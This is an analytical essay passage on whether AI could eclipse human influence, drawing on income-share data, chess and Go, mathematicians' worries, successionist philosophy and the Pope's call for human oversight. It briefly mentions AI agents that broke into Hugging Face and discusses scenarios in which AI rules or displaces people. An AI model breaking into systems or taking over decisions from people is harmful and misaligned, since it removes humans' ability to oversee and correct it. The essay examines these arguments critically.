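The most obvious economic measure is the share of income that goes to workers. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income (all the income that production in the country generates) in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income.

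The share began falling long before today's AI, from a peak of about 58% in 1970. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) puts it at 51.7% in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 50.9% in 2025, so most of the decline had happened by the end of 2022. Economists attribute the decline to cheaper computing, global trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive companies. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent gap between pay and profits also largely predate the AI boom.

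A second official measure of labour's share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows a similar pattern at a different level. It fell to 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that it had already dropped from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share has stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, though they used a different data series. If the share can fall this far without AI, a further fall is weak evidence that AI caused it.

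Even if AI caused a fall in workers' share of income, that wouldn't show that AI had gained influence. The money that workers lose goes to shareholders, landlords and lenders, who are people or organisations that people own. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, and many workers received some of the gains through their retirement accounts. This could concentrate power among fewer people, which is a serious problem but a different one from AI gaining influence.

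Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. If a company's income rises from 100 to 150 and the workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their pay rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while lowering labour's share of income, though it would increase inequality because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

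There are already signs of the resistance Jedlička expects. Hindustan Times reports that anger about the cost of living helped the Democrats win the midterm elections. Jason Draho, an asset manager at UBS, thinks another sharp fall in the workers' share would lead politicians to push back.

Anyone trying to detect a loss of influence to AI would have to look at decisions as well as income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends unsupervised, and how much of the economy's output belongs to AI as a category separate from labour and capital. These figures could rise while labour's share of income stayed the same. For example, an official who signs whatever an AI drafts still earns a full salary, which the national accounts record as income from human work.

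## What being eclipsed would mean for people, and whether it would be a loss

An official who signs whatever an AI drafts still draws a salary but no longer does most of the job. How bad that is depends on what the job was for. Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost anyone else, so their experience is a sensible place to start.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

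In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Most people who played Go kept playing, although some commentators had predicted they would give it up. The Dong-A Ilbo's *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’…바둑계서 찾은 “AI는 못하고 인간만 할 수 있는 것은?”* (2026) reports that the estimated number of South Koreans who know how to play fell by only 4% between 2015 and 2023, from 9.2 million to 8.83 million.

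Chess has grown, and its largest website had 268.6 million members in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Chess.com Down*, which credits the pandemic, a television series and online streamers for the growth. Many of those accounts must be idle, because the site hosts more than 10 million games a day, according to Observer's *How Chess.com Co-Founder Danny Rensch Turned a Centuries-Old Game Into a Media Empire* (2026), and 10 million games can involve at most 20 million players, or about 7% of the members.

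Professional Go players now learn from AI programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, by two games to one, with a two-stone head start in each game worth roughly 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) notes that some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, even three would have been difficult. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how KataGo opened the second game with one of the long sequences that AI brought into Go, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. Three games don't prove much, because a player with only a 30% chance of winning each would still win at least two about 22% of the time. Shin himself said he couldn't be confident of beating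 KataGo consistently with that head start.

Learning from AI has had drawbacks. Lee Sedol retired, and a long-standing study group of Korean professionals lost its purpose once players could study alone with a program, according to Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*. Hong Soon-man, a professor at Yonsei University, scored the novelty of professional play on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from about 0.3 in 2015 to almost 0.6 after AlphaGo, as players tried moves that nobody had dared to make, then fell again once they could all study with KataGo. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, Ryu Dong-wan, who trains young players, worries that children who always get the answer from AI will lose the ability to think for themselves.

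For a while, people could also help the programs play better. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who had computers too. As late as 2013, Tyler Cowen argued in a book that such teams still outplayed programs playing alone. It is hard to say when this stopped being true. The best remaining test is correspondence chess, in which players may consult any program and take days over a move. The great majority of games in its recent world championship finals have been draws, so the human partners rarely make a visible difference. But if perfect play leads to a draw, the results would not show whether the human partners had given good advice.

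A program that is far better than people on average can still be worse in some situations. In a 2023 study described in the Dong-A Ilbo, people beat the Go program KataGo more than 90% of the time by luring it into positions it wrongly evaluated as safe, where any amateur could have seen the danger. But people found this weakness with the help of another program, which researchers had trained to look for it.

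### Mathematicians who may leave

Mathematicians are at an earlier stage, and those starting their careers are gloomy. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. In the survey, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी* reports that 76.3% expected AI to make a permanent academic job harder to get, and 76.5% felt less motivated to do research.

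Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, so a later survey might have been gloomier still. But the form spread through colleagues and group chats, and worried people may have been keener to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. The headline figure also counts a fall from 90% to 85% the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. Nobody yet knows how many respondents will leave.

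Established mathematicians disagree about what will be left for people to do. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports the views of two winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, perhaps the subject's most prestigious prize. Yu Deng expects people to supply theories and ideas while AI does the "technical details", a term he expects to cover more as AI improves. Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at the whole job very soon. He points out that people have repeatedly named a part of mathematics that AI would never do, and AI has then done it.

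Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, predicted in 2000 that computers would take over the boring parts of mathematics and bring it a golden age, which probably wouldn't last long. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that an AI model has since twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. The chess teams had a similar golden age, which seems to have lasted a decade or two.

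### Rank, income, usefulness and understanding

Once a machine beats them, people are no longer the best, but they can still compete with one another. Chess organizers protect that competition by excluding machines, and Chess.com spends heavily on catching cheats. Mathematicians can't easily do the same, because a university that wants a theorem has little reason to refuse one from AI. Employers can therefore learn less about a mathematician from a publication record than they used to. One respondent to the survey asked how they could show a hiring committee that they were clever if an AI could replicate their papers.

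Whether people keep their income when AI surpasses them depends on what they are paid for. Go fans pay to watch two people do their best, as the professional Kim Ji-seok puts it, so a stronger program isn't a substitute. Shin earned 250 million won (about $168,000) from a match in which everyone knew the machine was the better player. But a university that pays for results may see AI as a substitute. Another respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a postdoc costing $40,000 a year, and had "no faith" that the administrator would choose well.

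Usefulness is harder to replace than income. A state can pay a mathematician to prove theorems that AI could prove in an hour, but it can't make anyone need the proofs. Chess players didn't have this problem when computers surpassed them, because nobody had needed their moves. People whose work serves others, such as nurses or engineers, would have more to lose than the players did, even if they kept their full pay.

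AI can add to people's understanding or reduce it. Several respondents read papers faster because AI answers their questions. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks, which a walker can cross without learning what the valley is like, and another felt that skipping the struggle was "making me stupider". A third had been stuck for weeks on an AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*, suggests treating OpenAI's October release like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, which others have to make sense of. People could still do this work, but they would need time and salaries.

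AI doesn't take away the pleasure of understanding something. One respondent thought it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then give it up because a machine does it better. That seems right for someone who can afford to do mathematics unpaid, or who has another job. But moving to another job works only while AI is still behind people in some activities. Go also provides very little evidence about eclipse in influence, because people still decide when the tournaments take place, who may enter and whether to switch KataGo off.

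### Four positions in a world run by abler systems

If AI systems more capable than people ran most of the world, people could be owners whom the systems serve as skilled staff, citizens protected by rules they no longer write, dependants who rely on the systems' goodwill, or rivals pushed aside. The table applies three of the earlier tests for eclipse in influence.

| People as | Who sets the goals | Whose refusal stops a decision | Who could reverse the arrangement |
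|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | The owners | The owners', if they understand the decision | The owners, if they can replace the staff |
| Protected citizens | AI, within the rules | A court's, where a rule applies | AI, unless the rules bind it |
| Dependants | AI | Nobody's, though AI may choose to listen | AI |
| Rivals | AI | Nobody's, unless people can defend what they hold | Probably nobody |

LeCun says that people will remain the bosses of AI staff cleverer than they are, and owners would be in that position. Keeping it would depend on somebody enforcing their property rights and on the AI doing what they want. Most people own too little to live on, so they would need a share of something larger, such as a public fund. Owners could also keep their property but lose control if they had no alternative to the AI they used. Professional Go players already face a mild version of this. Outside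 China, nearly all of them train with KataGo, and Hong Min-pyo, who manages South Korea's national team, says that training would suffer if KataGo's updates stopped, because China keeps its own leading program private.

As protected citizens, people would depend on more capable AI systems having reasons to keep the rules that protect them. Foreign residents often live safely in countries where they can't vote, largely because the courts that protect them also protect voters. AI systems might likewise uphold contracts because they trade with one another, which would help protect people's savings. But AI doesn't need clean air or edible food, so AI systems might have the least reason to keep the rules people need most. Legal protection can also come too late. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota by treaty, but Congress took the land in 1877 after prospectors found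 gold there. The Supreme Court didn't rule until 1980 that the Lakota were owed compensation, which came to more than $100 million, and they refused the money because they wanted the land back.

Dependants would have no such claim and would rely on AI caring about them. It might care a great deal and still overrule them. Loving owners feed their cats and get them medical treatment, but they usually have them neutered too. The AI's goodwill would also have to last each time one system replaced another. If each new generation had a 99% chance of inheriting it, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). People could improve those odds only by checking the successors, which would mean keeping some control.

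If people were AI's rivals, they would keep only what they could defend or what AI didn't want. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and trucks took over their work and farmers found other uses for the pasture, though nobody was hostile to the animals. Unlike horses, people own land and can pass laws about it. If they lost those advantages, they would have to live somewhere that AI had no use for.

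Different people could be in different positions at the same time. A large shareholder might be an owner of AI systems while a neighbour with no savings depended on the goodwill of the same systems.

### Whether abler machines would be rightful heirs

Some writers think being replaced need not be a loss. Moravec, who compared people with South America's marsupials, also called future robots our "mind children" and expected humanity to fade away like an aged parent while the robots made their own way. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not fear it. Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, organises discussions about a "worthy successor", meaning an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Critics call this view successionism.

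Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, gave an unusually blunt argument for it in the magazine Philosophy Now in 2007. He is a philosopher at Binghamton University, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People do enormous harm to one another and to other species.
2. Much of this harm comes from evolved tendencies that education can't remove.
3. People could build machines that have what is good in humanity, including art and science, without those tendencies.
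4. So people should build them and then "exit, stage left".

The second step is weak even if Dietrich is right about where the tendencies come from. Historians estimate that homicide rates in western Europe have fallen by more than 90% since the Middle Ages, far too quickly for evolution to be the cause. The third step was speculation in 2007 and still is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so despite having learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Dietrich also doesn't explain why people should have to go. If good machines would improve the world, people could build them and stay, perhaps with the machines' help in doing less damage.

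Dietrich considers the objection that such machines would be dull because they would be given a finished scientific view of the world, leaving nothing to inspire them to make art or pursue deep questions. He replies that philosophical problems would still puzzle them, above all why they were conscious. This assumes that they would be conscious. He expected engineers to discover the algorithms of the human mind and then remove the bad parts, which would give some reason to think that the resulting machines had feelings. Today's developers have instead trained large networks to predict text and complete tasks, so that reason doesn't apply to existing machines.

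Critics of succession worry that the AIs that replaced us might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI. This uncertainty favours waiting, because humanity could still hand over to AI later if the evidence improved, but couldn't come back from extinction if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

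Ability doesn't confer a right to rule either. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better than others what to do is enough to make someone their boss. The best player in a chess club, for example, doesn't get to set the membership fee. A successionist can reply that passengers obey a ship's captain and children obey their parents because of superior ability. But passengers choose to board, and parents' authority ends when their children grow up. A permanent ruler whom nobody chose would need a justification other than superior intelligence.

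Self-government may matter even if the ruler is kind. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined people living under a benevolent, all-seeing despot. He thought they would become passive, because people who can't affect a decision have little reason to think about it. Ryu's worry about his Go pupils is similar. But about 60 million people die each year, and if a kind AI ruler could prevent half of those deaths, defenders of self-government would have to explain why keeping it was worth 30 million lives a year. They could avoid this choice if AI gave people the cures without ruling them, as human researchers do today.

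### Merging with AI

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that people and AI become one team, so that people would be neither ruled nor replaced. He expected conflict if two species wanted the same thing and only one could have it. He wrote that merging was probably humanity's best case and had already begun, since people take direction from their phones and social media feeds affect how they feel. He thought it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

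Those forms are too different to share a name. Someone who follows a phone's suggestions is easier to steer, which is nearly the opposite of gaining influence. An implant that let people think with AI as they now think with their own memory would be a better candidate, but it has the same problem as the chess teams. Suppose the machine part of a merged person takes a tenth of a second over each decision and refers one decision in a hundred to the brain, which takes ten seconds. A hundred decisions then take about 20 seconds, while a fully artificial rival takes ten. The brain would have to improve the results enough to justify doubling the time. If it didn't, competition would reward people for consulting it less, until someone who began as a human was mostly a machine.

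Merging with AI might still be worthwhile for people who care more about understanding its discoveries than about keeping up with it. But it could also divide people. According to Zvi's *RTMH*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, warns against trying to fix humanity's limits and weaknesses, partly because this can lead to inequality.

### Decisions the Pope would reserve for people

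The encyclical, published in May 2026, takes the opposite view to the successionists. An excerpt printed as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance* grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing capacity, but holds that it has no experiences or conscience and doesn't understand what it produces. The Pope concludes that machines are tools. Speaking to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October, he opposed giving machines rights or legal personhood, because the people they harmed would then face "a faceless entity" with no human answerable for it.

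Pope Leo also said that people must never hand over decisions about someone's life or freedom, or the use of force. He wants people to oversee these decisions in a way that is "effective, informed and responsible", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. The encyclical had already called it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible lethal decisions to AI, according to Africanews' *Disarm AI to protect against new forms of slavery, Pope Leo warns* (2026). In an August address to legislators, published by the Vatican (2026), he called for independent oversight and a political system that "does not abdicate its responsibility".

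Zvi thinks the Pope is wrong to deny that AI can think, and notes that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the encyclical's launch, also disagreed with the Pope on this. The demand for oversight doesn't depend on who is right. If some AI turned out to be conscious, it might deserve protection and perhaps a say, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide alone who goes to prison.

The demand for human oversight will be hardest to defend when oversight makes decisions worse. Suppose an AI gets 1% of medical decisions wrong. A doctor reviews them all, catches half of the mistakes, and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct decisions. The error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5% (0.5% + 0.99 × 2%). To improve on the AI while still catching half of its mistakes, the doctor would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. Chess players faced the same problem when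 their advice to computers stopped helping, but medical mistakes can kill people.

The Pope's own words would allow an arrangement with fewer drawbacks. He asked that people be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them when necessary and get a remedy for any harm. A hospital could do this without having a doctor second-guess every diagnosis, as long as patients could appeal to someone with the power to change the outcome and the hospital could still stop using the system. No one can appeal a missile strike afterwards, so the overseer needs the information and the time to refuse before anyone fires.
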